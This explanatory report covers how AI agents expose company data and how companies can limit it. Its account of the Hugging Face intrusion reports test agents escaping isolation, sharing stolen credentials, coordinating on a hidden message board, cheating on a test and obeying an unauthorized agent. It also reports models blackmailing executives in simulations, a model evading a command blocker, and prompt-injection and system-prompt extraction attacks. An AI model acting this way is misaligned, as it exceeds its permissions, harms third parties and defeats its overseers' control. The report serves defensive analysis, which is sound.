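An organisation can lose data to an AI agent without using one. In October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory titled "AI Agents as Attack Vectors". Several AI developers had told the authorities that agents they were testing had exceeded their assigned tasks and reached working systems at Indian organisations, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). The agents read business records that contained personal data and confidential material. The organisations had not installed the agents or given them any task.

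The agents got in with credentials and connection settings exposed in application settings and public code, and through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. CERT-In blamed ordinary security lapses for all the recent incidents it had observed. None of the organisations knew about the access until the developers found it in their own records and reported it, so there may be other cases that no developer has found or disclosed. An organisation that doesn't know about the access also can't warn the people whose records an agent has read.

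The advisory also covers a separate campaign in which criminals used publicly available AI tools to attack Indian organisations for money. In these attacks, the time from first access to final damage fell from days to a few hours.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of an agent leaving its assigned systems is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company didn't know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model it never planned to release.

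The models were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. But they could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. The following sequence comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the 27 June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

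| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on the package server, the start of what OpenAI calls a message board |
| 26 May | An agent uses the server to reach the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, but staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–8 July | Heavy use by the agents crashes the server; OpenAI rebuilds it, and agents soon regain internet access and start a new message board |
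| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shares them with the others |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the intrusion |

The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board, and some of them may have no known solution. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent got its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

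GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied private test data from Hugging Face into a dataset that anyone could open.

Some agents declined to take part and wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical. Another stopped because it thought an attack on Hugging Face was outside its task, then continued when a second agent, which had no authority to give permission, told it in a message to go ahead. Prompt injection exploits a similar tendency to follow unauthorized instructions.

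OpenAI argues that its commercial products are much safer than the models in the test. In later experiments, a model was over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it when it ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The second claim is less reassuring, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. It should be good at catching the same behaviour again, but OpenAI's claim doesn't show how well it would catch different behaviour.

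Hugging Face did better than the Indian organisations by detecting the intrusion itself, with AI-assisted monitoring. It then asked commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the credentials in those records from reaching another provider.

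The agents also got into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud service, and used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They only read data in two of those accounts. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

Similar incidents have occurred in other tests. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (August 2026) reported unauthorised actions by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Later that year, the American start-up Trajectory Labs gave an agent running on Gemini 4 Argon a mathematical problem that didn't exist. According to 商傳媒, the agent sent more than 36,000 requests to the research group Epoch AI in three hours, tried to get into its database and impersonated one of its employees. Trajectory Labs suspended tests that were not fully isolated.

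The ExploitGym agents and the Trajectory Labs agent kept trying to complete their tasks when no legitimate solution was within reach. Business questions can create the same situation. For example, an analyst may ask for a competitor's profit margin when no source the agent can use contains it. An ordinary research agent has more safeguards and far less ability to act than these test agents did, so it will most likely report that it couldn't find the figure. The risk is higher for an agent that can run code and has already read a password it didn't need.

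### Simulated corporate espionage

In the cases above, agents exposed data as a by-product of trying to finish a task. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would deliberately act against the company they worked for. The 16 models tested came from several developers and worked in invented companies, where they could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. The researchers gave each model a harmless business goal, then had the company either change direction so that it no longer shared the goal or threaten to replace the model. Models from every developer sometimes acted against the company, for example by blackmailing executives or leaking sensitive information to a competitor. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

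The main criticism is that the scenarios were unrealistic. Anthropic acknowledged that it had left the models few options besides failure and harm, and had placed the important facts conspicuously close together. A model might treat such a scenario as a story in which it is meant to use the incriminating email. Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was probably in a test. This could mean that the test exaggerates the danger, or that models behave better when they suspect someone is watching. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised research on scheming AI more generally in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), for relying on anecdotes and attributing human traits to models. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such misbehaviour in real deployments.

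The Hugging Face intrusion partly weakens the objection about realism. OpenAI hadn't written a story to tempt its models, yet they also faced a choice between failing and doing harm, and many chose harm. But they were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and they were trying to get a test answer, with no sign that they were trying to help a competitor. A company that gives a research agent access to its mailboxes is more likely to face a leak like those in Cyberhaven's test, because such a leak requires only an ordinary task and permission to publish.

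## Limits on what an agent can read and send

A company can limit leaks at each point on the data's path, from the files an agent opens to the copies that remain after a run. Each measure stops only some failures, and most make the agent less useful.

### Permissions and access tokens

An agent can't leak a file it has never read, so a company can limit leaks by giving the agent its own login and opening only the folders a task needs, instead of letting it inherit an employee's full access. This protects the other folders against hijacking, careless disclosure and stolen tokens, but not the folders the agent needs. ShadowLeak, for example, took data from the inbox the user had asked the agent to research.

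Someone also has to decide what the task needs, and a broad request such as "tell me about our suppliers" could require almost anything. *APEX* (2026), a paper on protecting agents while they run, describes a defence that works out access limits from the user's stated goal and enforces them at every tool call. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions (2026) recommends just-in-time grants, which give an agent a permission only when it needs it and after explicit authorisation. Someone has to stop and approve each grant, and may not be able to tell whether a file matters until the agent has read it.

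Narrow permissions can also prevent useful discoveries. In the insulin pump example, the agent linked the wrong doses to batch 7 only because someone had shared the complaints folder too widely. Correct permissions would have protected the patients' names, but the agent would not have found the sensor problem.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them. A token that expired within an hour would have given the Drift thieves far less time. But many services also issue a second, longer-lived token for renewing the first, so a short expiry helps little if a thief finds both in the same place. Short expiry can also make users sign in more often and interrupt agents that run overnight.

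### Separating private files from the web

To steal data through an agent, a hijacker needs one that can read private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside. *Agentic AI security explained*, by the security software vendor Vectra AI, calls this combination the "Lethal Trifecta". A research agent normally has all three abilities. A company can separate them by running one agent on its internal files without web access, and another on the web without access to those files.

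A planted web page then can't make the web agent leak the company's email, and the internal agent can't put a secret into a web search. A stranger could still distort the internal agent's report by emailing it, but the agent has no direct way to send anything out, provided it also has no connectors that pass its queries to an outside company.

The drawback is that neither agent can use what the other has found unless someone passes it on, and that transfer can leak information.

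### Why a research plan cannot be fixed in advance

Another design, known as plan-then-execute, keeps a single agent but fixes its steps before it reads anything untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) examines this design. A model first turns the user's request into a plan that sets out the agent's tool calls, and the agent then carries it out. A model may still read an email to extract a date or write a summary, but the email can't add a step. If the email contains an instruction to contact an unknown server, nothing should happen, because the plan includes no such call.

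Planted text can still corrupt a value that the plan uses, such as the wording of a reply. To decide what counts as a leak, the paper compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. If the user asked for a reply to a meeting request, revealing a free afternoon is acceptable because the reference agent would reveal it too. A reply that also includes a secret the plan never releases is a security failure.

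The design suits a request such as "find Fabrikam's latest invoice and send the total to accounts". It doesn't suit Microsoft's example of Product P, because a plan written before the agent read the sales report couldn't include a search about feature F. *APEX* likewise notes that designs that keep untrusted data away from the component that makes decisions can't support a task whose plan depends on what the agent reads.

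Luo and colleagues conclude that these methods can protect actions outside the research itself, such as sending the report, but not the direction of the research. Their survey lists the assumption behind each kind of defence and the conditions in which it fails. These are the entries most relevant to company data:

| Defence | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding risky kinds of source, such as forums | Someone can list the risky kinds | Planted text is on another kind of page; the agent also loses useful sources |
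| Separating instructions from data | An attack contains instructions | The text misleads without instructing, or the attacker adapts to the defence |
| Detecting suspicious text | Planted text looks unusual | The text is persuasive and reads normally |
| Keeping searches close to the original question | Straying from the question is a detectable sign of attack | Legitimate research strays too |
| Controlling privileges and the flow of information | The steps can be fixed before the agent reads data | The research plan depends on the data |
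| Making queries more private | A model acting as an observer can measure leaks | Privacy and usefulness conflict |
| Filtering the final output | Harm is visible in the text | The report looks normal but relies on a planted source |

Keeping searches close to the question is a compromise between a fixed plan and a free one. The survey cites a test of only ten questions in which this reduced the rate at which planted documents contaminated the research from 38.5% to 18.3%.

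A company can set many limits before a run starts, including which systems the agent may open, whether it can send email and who receives the report. The agent then chooses its own searches within those limits, so its search queries could still carry confidential data out of the company.

### Detecting planted instructions

Developers train models to ignore planted instructions and also put filters around the models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document on the model's safety tests, describes two such filters. One inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it, the other blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, and an attack has to get past both.

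Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a firm that develops tools for attacking AI systems in tests. Several AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped create it. The version in Anthropic's card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked on several models. The attacks are meant to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or spend money. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's figures come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

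| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell the models they are reporting on, and their test conditions differ slightly. OpenAI's version of the benchmark has 1,810 attacks. GPT-6 Astra ran with its safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without protections specific to prompt injection. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with a newer version on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

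The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 is an average over different kinds of work. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used tools. A research agent that reads through connectors is most like the tool-using agents, which is encouraging. But the benchmark doesn't test long research runs, in which one misleading page can affect many later searches. OpenAI has dropped its older injection tests for connectors and for search because recent models pass them so easily that the tests no longer show differences between models.

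The results also depend on how hard the attacker tries. Anthropic gave Gray Swan's automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 31 scenarios. Filters for planted text cut this to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know their target so well or get so many attempts unnoticed. Still, both rates are well above the 0.3% for coding in the other benchmark. In this test, only 0.3% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 without the filters, so a company can't assume that the model with the best score on one test is the safest for its own use.

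Low attack success rates can also rise as attackers find new methods. The Decoder reported that, at release, Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, and that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By September, after Anthropic's report had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate was 4.8%. The test conditions had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

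Even a low success rate matters when attackers can easily make many attempts. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, so about one of those thousand emails would succeed if the benchmark's average applied to them. Determined attackers have also beaten many published defences, including twelve in one study cited by *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*.

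A web page can mislead an agent without containing any instructions for injection detection to find. Luo and colleagues planted pages that introduced an invented measure for comparing products. Across 3,520 simulated research runs, the product they promoted became the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports, and injection detection failed to prevent this. The experiment covered bad recommendations, not leaks, but an agent that adopts the invented measure will probably search for it too, so an outsider can influence the agent's queries without giving it instructions.

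Detection also does not help when an agent publishes a confidential file on its own initiative. A detector can block legitimate work too, because business emails often contain instructions. "Please send the revised figures to Anna," for example, could be a colleague's request or an attack.

### What researchers have not tested

None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues coded ran an end-to-end poisoning test on a commercial product. In such a test, researchers would plant material where the product could find it and trace its effects through to the final report. One obstacle is ethical, since the planted pages could mislead real users. Luo and colleagues ran their own experiment in an offline simulation, so it doesn't fill this gap. Their count also excludes company blogs and news reports, so it omits demonstrations such as ShadowLeak.

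Only four of the 34 studies concern confidentiality. Fourteen tested a defence, and eight of those relied on prompts or surface-level detection, methods that existing attacks have bypassed. Almost none let the attacker adapt to the defence. Companies choosing a research agent therefore have little independent evidence about how the whole product behaves under attack and must rely mostly on developers' tests of the models.

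### Restricting outbound addresses

If an agent can contact only approved addresses, a hijacker can't have it send data to a new server. This restriction would have stopped ShadowLeak, but it doesn't stop data from leaving through an approved service, as it did in EchoLeak, or in a query to an approved search engine. Removing names and figures from queries, or training the model to write more discreet ones, reduces how much the queries reveal.

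Each route by which an agent can send data out needs its own restriction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that had deep research, connectors, a web browser and a terminal for running code. The terminal's network access was limited, but that limit alone would not have contained the agent because it also had the browser. Luo and colleagues warn that a finished report could also leak data through anything it loads automatically from another site, such as an image. A company can avoid this by having reports open as plain text or with outside content blocked.

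A short list of approved sites works for an agent that checks the same ten regulators' websites every morning. It would badly limit an open-ended market study, because the best source may be a site the company doesn't know about. A looser rule could let the agent open any address a search engine returns, provided it doesn't change the address. This rule would not stop every leak, because the ZombieAgent attack took data out one character at a time without adding anything to a web address.

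### Human approval before sending

Approval is most useful when an agent is about to do something visible, such as publish a report or email a customer. In most of the Cyberhaven runs that ended in a disclosure, the agent published before the user had replied to anything. A required pause before publishing would have given a person the chance to notice the disclosure.

OpenAI tested a weaker form of approval, in which written instructions tell the model when to stop and ask. The tasks were set in realistic workplace applications and were deliberately confusing, but each could be completed safely. With the instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, but its data exfiltration rate fell only from 14.1% to 8.8%. GPT-6 Astra's exfiltration rate was 4.3% without the instructions and 4.5% with them. A likely reason the instructions did less to prevent exfiltration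 is that a purchase is easy to recognise as needing approval, while a disclosure may be one sentence in an ordinary message.

Tech Jack Solutions recommends a fixed checkpoint before any external data transfer. This is safer than relying on the model to decide when to ask, but it is hard to apply to web searches. If a run sends 100 queries and a person spends ten seconds on each, the review takes about 17 minutes, and someone who has approved 80 harmless queries may not read the next one carefully. Even a careful reviewer can miss a secret that is revealed only when several queries are combined.

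A second AI model can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature that uses one to block unsafe commands. OpenAI tested how models reacted just after a command was blocked. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A model reviewer saves time, but it must be independent enough that the agent can't bypass it or change its settings.

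### Logging and short retention

A log can show what an agent read and where it sent data, though it doesn't stop a leak. It has to record the files the agent opened, its queries and the addresses it contacted, as well as its final report. Tech Jack Solutions adds that the agent must not be able to alter the log. Someone also has to act on what the log shows. OpenAI had an alert about its agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, but staff let the evaluation continue.

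Companies can add decoys to make suspicious behaviour easier to spot. *APEX* describes defences that use planted items a normal run has no reason to touch, so that opening one raises an alarm. This may work badly with research agents, which often open files they don't need. The alarm would go off during legitimate work, and staff might start to ignore it.

Short retention periods limit what a thief can later find in a provider's systems or an employee's chat history, but they can't recover data that has already left or delete reports that users have downloaded. Deleting logs early also destroys evidence. Context.ai found an intruder in March 2026 but concluded only in April that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens. By then, a company that deleted its logs after a week could not have checked what those tokens had been used to open.

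One compromise is to delete the text of a run quickly but keep a list of the files and addresses involved for a year. The list would contain fewer secrets than the text, but it could not prove exactly what the agent sent. Some customers can't freely choose how soon to delete the text, because Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models.

### Official guidance

Official guidance on agents is recent and still developing. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments to help it develop security guidelines for AI agent systems. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a research and policy organisation, submitted a response.

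The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, also issued guidance on agentic AI in 2026 with partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Iternal's *Agentic AI Security Risks & the CISO Checklist* (2026), a vendor's guide, draws on that guidance and on material from NIST. Tech Jack Solutions tells companies to review every agent system against joint guidance from CISA and the National Security Agency before deploying it. Even without solving prompt injection, a company can fix the exposed credentials and overly broad permissions that India's CERT-In blamed in its October advisory.

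### An invented example: one agent or two

Suppose a packaging company's resin supplier wants to raise its price by 9%, and the purchasing manager asks whether to accept. The manager's mailbox shows that the company has six weeks of resin left and that the board would accept a 7% rise. Market prices and the names of other suppliers are on the web.

In the first set-up, one agent can access the whole mailbox and the web. It learns about the six weeks, searches for firms that can deliver 400 tonnes of food-grade resin in that time, and recommends a counter-offer. The manager gets a good answer in 20 minutes.

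The second set-up uses two agents. An internal agent reads only the supplier folder and the stock reports, and writes questions to research on the web. The manager reviews them and changes "Who can deliver 400 tonnes within six weeks?" to "Which firms sell food-grade resin in Europe, and how fast do they deliver?" A web agent receives only the approved questions and returns its findings to the internal agent, which combines them with the company's files and reports only to the manager.

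| Event | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| A planted web page hijacks the agent that reads it | The agent can send out anything in the mailbox | The web agent can send out the approved questions |
| A planted email hijacks the agent that reads it | The agent can send out anything in the mailbox | The internal agent can put a secret in its note, which leaks if the manager approves it |
| Someone watches the searches | They may learn about the six-week deadline | They may learn that someone is comparing resin suppliers |
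| A thief steals the mailbox token | The thief can read the whole mailbox | The thief can read one folder, if the token is limited to it |
| The research raises a new question | The agent searches again at once | The manager has to review another note |

The second set-up reduces what a hijacker can take, but it doesn't make either model harder to hijack. The web agent's findings may also contain planted text, which would reach the internal agent and could influence its next note. The manager therefore has to read every note as carefully as the first.

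If the research takes five rounds and each note takes five minutes to review, the manager spends 25 minutes on a task that previously took almost none. The answer may also be worse because the web agent has no information about the deadline. It may list suppliers that need three months and miss a small one that keeps resin in stock nearby.

For a routine order, the company might reasonably choose one agent with narrower mailbox access and a filter on its queries. If the manager were secretly preparing to buy the supplier, the extra 25 minutes would be easy to justify.

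## Industrial espionage, trade secrets and market-sensitive information

A spy with access to a company's research agent can search every system the agent reaches, get summaries of the results and see what the company has asked it, whereas a single stolen file reveals only what its author wrote down. The law treats such a theft differently from a careless disclosure, and whether the company keeps any rights in the information can depend on which of the two occurred.

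### What a spy gains from an agent

Stealing a trade secret used to require finding the information, obtaining it and getting it out of the company, according to *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI*, a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. An employee can now do most of this by asking the company's AI about its pricing strategy or an unreleased product, without opening a document or moving a file. The alert mentions that a former Google engineer, whom a jury convicted of economic espionage, pasted source code into PDF files to get it past Google's leak-detection software. An employee may not need to disguise an AI agent's summary this way, because the summary can have almost no wording in common with its sources.

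An employee can also spread questions to an AI agent over several weeks, asking about one stage of a manufacturing process at a time and combining the answers at home. This would not trigger alerts for bulk downloads. Quinn Emanuel adds that many AI platforms let users export their history and stored memory to another account, which a departing employee could do in a few minutes.

An agent that can search across a company's systems is most useful to a spy who doesn't know the company, because it can find what the engineers call a project and which of 30 folders holds the test results. Its ready-made summaries are less of an advantage than they were, because spies now have agents of their own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who had Claude search a technology company's databases, pick out proprietary information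 and sort it by intelligence value. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check its work. A report that the victim's own staff had already corrected would save them that checking.

A company's questions to an AI research agent are hard to get from any other source. Its chat history might show someone asking in March who makes a certain sensor, in April what buyers pay for companies like those, and in May how regulators treat mergers in that industry. Together, these questions could reveal a planned acquisition even if no document mentions one. Questions also show what a company has failed to work out. A rival who reads forty questions about why a coating peels off learns that the product isn't ready.

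### Documented espionage in 2025 and 2026

Most of the public evidence on spies and AI agents comes from AI developers, especially Anthropic, and is about agents that the attackers ran themselves. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and it presents these cases partly as a reason for defenders to use Claude too.

Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign in September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

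Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest case of industrial espionage. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. The group learned the system's design, its parts list, which suppliers it depended on, and details of an unannounced product. The group also used stolen Microsoft 365 tokens to take mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

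The spies opened the drone companies' mail directly and used their own AI to organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A research agent at one of the companies could have searched the same mailboxes, but a company that kept such agents out would still have been exposed to this theft.

Criminals took AI credentials as well as data. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, stole keys to AI services from several victims and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such a key lets a thief run a model at the victim's expense but, unlike a connector's access token, doesn't normally open the victim's mailbox. After breaking into one software provider, the suspected affiliates also collected more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

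In one confirmed theft, a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests, and the vendor's own AI system revealed its keys to several AI providers. A later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Anthropic also saw several attackers use prompt injection to take keys from companies that resell access to AI models.

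Prompt injection has led to real thefts, but the thieves in these cases took keys, and none of the systems was a research agent reading business documents. The theft of the Drift tokens fits the same pattern. The published cases provide little evidence about thefts by insiders, who can question an agent under their own names without leaving any sign that an AI developer would notice.

In April 2026, the White House science office said China was running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, takes the AI developer's know-how rather than its customers' files. Elon Musk has since admitted in court that his American company xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

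### What the law counts as a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive is very similar. The information must not be generally known or easily available to people in the relevant field, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

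An agent's report can pass these tests even if every fact in it is public, since both systems can protect a valuable combination of public facts. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that trade secret law, unlike patent law, requires no human inventor, so a report can qualify even though a machine wrote it.

A trade secret can keep its legal protection after a theft. The owner can sue the thief and any competitor who bought the information knowing it was stolen. But the owner has to show that it took reasonable precautions before the theft. Chambers' *Will AI Upend IP?* (2026), by lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges, lists what courts usually look for: confidentiality agreements, access on a need-to-know basis, staff training and labels on documents. A company that let every employee's agent open every design would have trouble showing that it limited access to those who needed it. If the thief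 posts the secret online, the owner may win damages from the thief but have no claim against a rival who later comes across it innocently.

Voluntary disclosure is more dangerous. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that owners lose their rights when they disclose a secret to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential. The obligation also has to last. Chambers describes a 2024 appeal, *Analog Technologies v. Analog Devices*, in which a trade secret claim failed because the companies' agreement no longer limited how the recipient could use the information. A company leaving an AI provider should therefore check that the provider's duty of confidentiality outlasts the contract.

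### Trinidad v. OpenAI

Rebecca Trinidad, a ChatGPT user who represented herself in court, said she had invented ways to give AI systems a lasting identity and to make several agents work together. She accused OpenAI of turning her ideas into products, including a published guide to building a deep research agent. In its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected her trade secret claim because she had described no measures to keep the ideas secret. She had given them to OpenAI by developing them in ChatGPT.

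Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output, but the judge said that owning information doesn't make it secret. She also argued that the terms were unfair. The judge said this didn't matter because the question was whether she had protected the information, not whether her consent was binding.

The judge signed the order on 5 January 2026, though Ropes & Gray dates the decision to 2025 in its main text and 2026 in a footnote. Trinidad had sued in July 2025.

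The decision is a weak precedent, and other courts don't have to follow it. The judge called the idea behind her claims "highly improbable", and courts had repeatedly dismissed her similar lawsuits against other AI companies as frivolous. Nobody with legal training argued her side. The order does not quote the terms that applied to her account or examine whether OpenAI owed her a duty of confidentiality.

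Lawyers have nevertheless drawn broad conclusions from it. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* combines it with *United States v. Heppner*, a 2026 ruling on attorney-client privilege, and concludes that sharing a secret with a public AI platform without safeguards is legally the same as disclosing it to the world. This overstates the actual exposure, since a competitor can't read someone else's chats. But the practical advice to use safeguards is sound, because an owner who discloses a secret without any promise of confidentiality may lose the trade secret claim even if nobody else ever sees it.

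### How far Trinidad reaches business accounts

The reasoning in *Trinidad* depends on the provider having no duty of confidentiality, but business contracts usually create one. IPWatchdog says it is unsettled whether an enterprise licence counts as a reasonable measure, but compares one to a nondisclosure agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted. It says the licence alone would probably not be enough. A court would probably also ask which employees could use the AI system, what they were allowed to enter and whether anyone had trained them.

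Providers keep some business data to detect abuse, even under zero-retention arrangements. This seems a weak reason to treat the data as disclosed, because keeping a copy under a duty of confidentiality is not the same as disclosing it. Accountants and cloud storage companies also keep copies of their clients' secrets.

*Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), by two intellectual property specialists at the law firm Venable, takes a stricter view. It argues that information loses its secrecy as soon as it becomes part of a system designed to retain and reuse it, because nobody can reliably remove it. It cites *Waymo v. Uber*, in which the court worried that Waymo's self-driving designs had entered Uber's engineering work. But Uber was a competitor using the designs to build its own cars, which is very different from a supplier storing a customer's files under contract.

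The warning about agent memory is more convincing. Many agents keep notes and summaries between sessions, so a formula an engineer enters in one task may appear in another. If the second task is a report for a contractor who has signed no confidentiality agreement, the company has disclosed the formula to someone free to use it, whatever the AI provider has promised.

The hardest case is a work mailbox connected to an employee's personal AI account, which puts the company's mail under consumer terms. The employer can argue that it never agreed to this and that the employee broke the rules, but the other side will ask whether there were any rules and what the company did to enforce them. The same Bloomberg Law article cites surveys in which about four in ten employees admitted entering sensitive work information into AI tools without permission, so a company could not easily claim to be surprised.

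Secrets inferred from an agent's searches fall somewhere between theft and disclosure. In a comparable American case from 1970, two photographers working for a client they wouldn't name took pictures from an aeroplane of a chemical plant that Du Pont was building in Texas. An appeals court held that this could be an improper way to get a trade secret even though the photographers had not trespassed, and that Du Pont did not have to put a roof over the unfinished plant. A rival who secretly intercepted an agent's queries might face the same argument, but a website owner who only read the site's own visitor records probably would not, because the company's agent had chosen to go there.

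### Prompt injection as the alleged theft

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical. According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), a Pathway co-founder opened an account with the professional identification number of a Florida medical professional. OpenEvidence accuses Pathway of then making dozens of prompt injection attempts to get the system prompt, the standing instructions given to OpenEvidence's model. OpenEvidence said it did not know how much Pathway had obtained.

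Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reported that the trade secret claim most interested lawyers and academics. US law allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. OpenEvidence compared ordinary testing of a rival's AI to tasting a competitor's soft drink, and prompt injection to sneaking into the factory for the recipe. The obvious reply is that Pathway typed questions into a product and read the answers. The Weil lawyers writing in Chambers think a court could take either view. If a legitimate user can get the instructions just by asking, they may be too easy to obtain to count as a secret. But OpenEvidence's terms banned prompt injection, and breaching a duty can make the method of obtaining information improper.

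OpenEvidence's best argument may have been the false identity, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. A court could therefore have ruled against Pathway without deciding whether prompt injection is theft. Chambers notes the opposite risk. If an easily available number is enough to open an account, the defence will argue that access was effectively unrestricted.

No court answered these questions in the Pathway case. After Doximity, an online network for doctors, bought Pathway, OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 to pursue the same allegations in its existing case against Doximity (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025)). OpenEvidence settled a third case, against Veracity Health, soon afterwards. It settled with Doximity in October 2026 (Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026)).

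A company whose research agent leaked secrets through an attack like ShadowLeak would have a stronger claim than OpenEvidence had, because the secrets would come from a private mailbox and the attacker would not be a customer trying out a public product. US law also lists "espionage through electronic or other means" as improper. The dispute would more likely be about the company's own precautions. Chambers expects courts to ask whether companies tested public AI products against prompt injection, logged activity and limited what each login could reach. The same questions make sense for internal agents. Because the law requires only reasonable protection, a successful attack would not prove that the company had failed to provide it.

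### Leaked inventions and patents

A leak can also prevent a company from patenting an invention. Under the European Patent Convention, an invention must be new on the day of filing, and anything already public counts against it, including the inventor's own publications. Telling one person who is free to pass the information on can be enough to make it public. An AI provider with a contractual duty of confidentiality is not free to do so, but it is less certain how a patent office would treat an invention typed into a consumer account.

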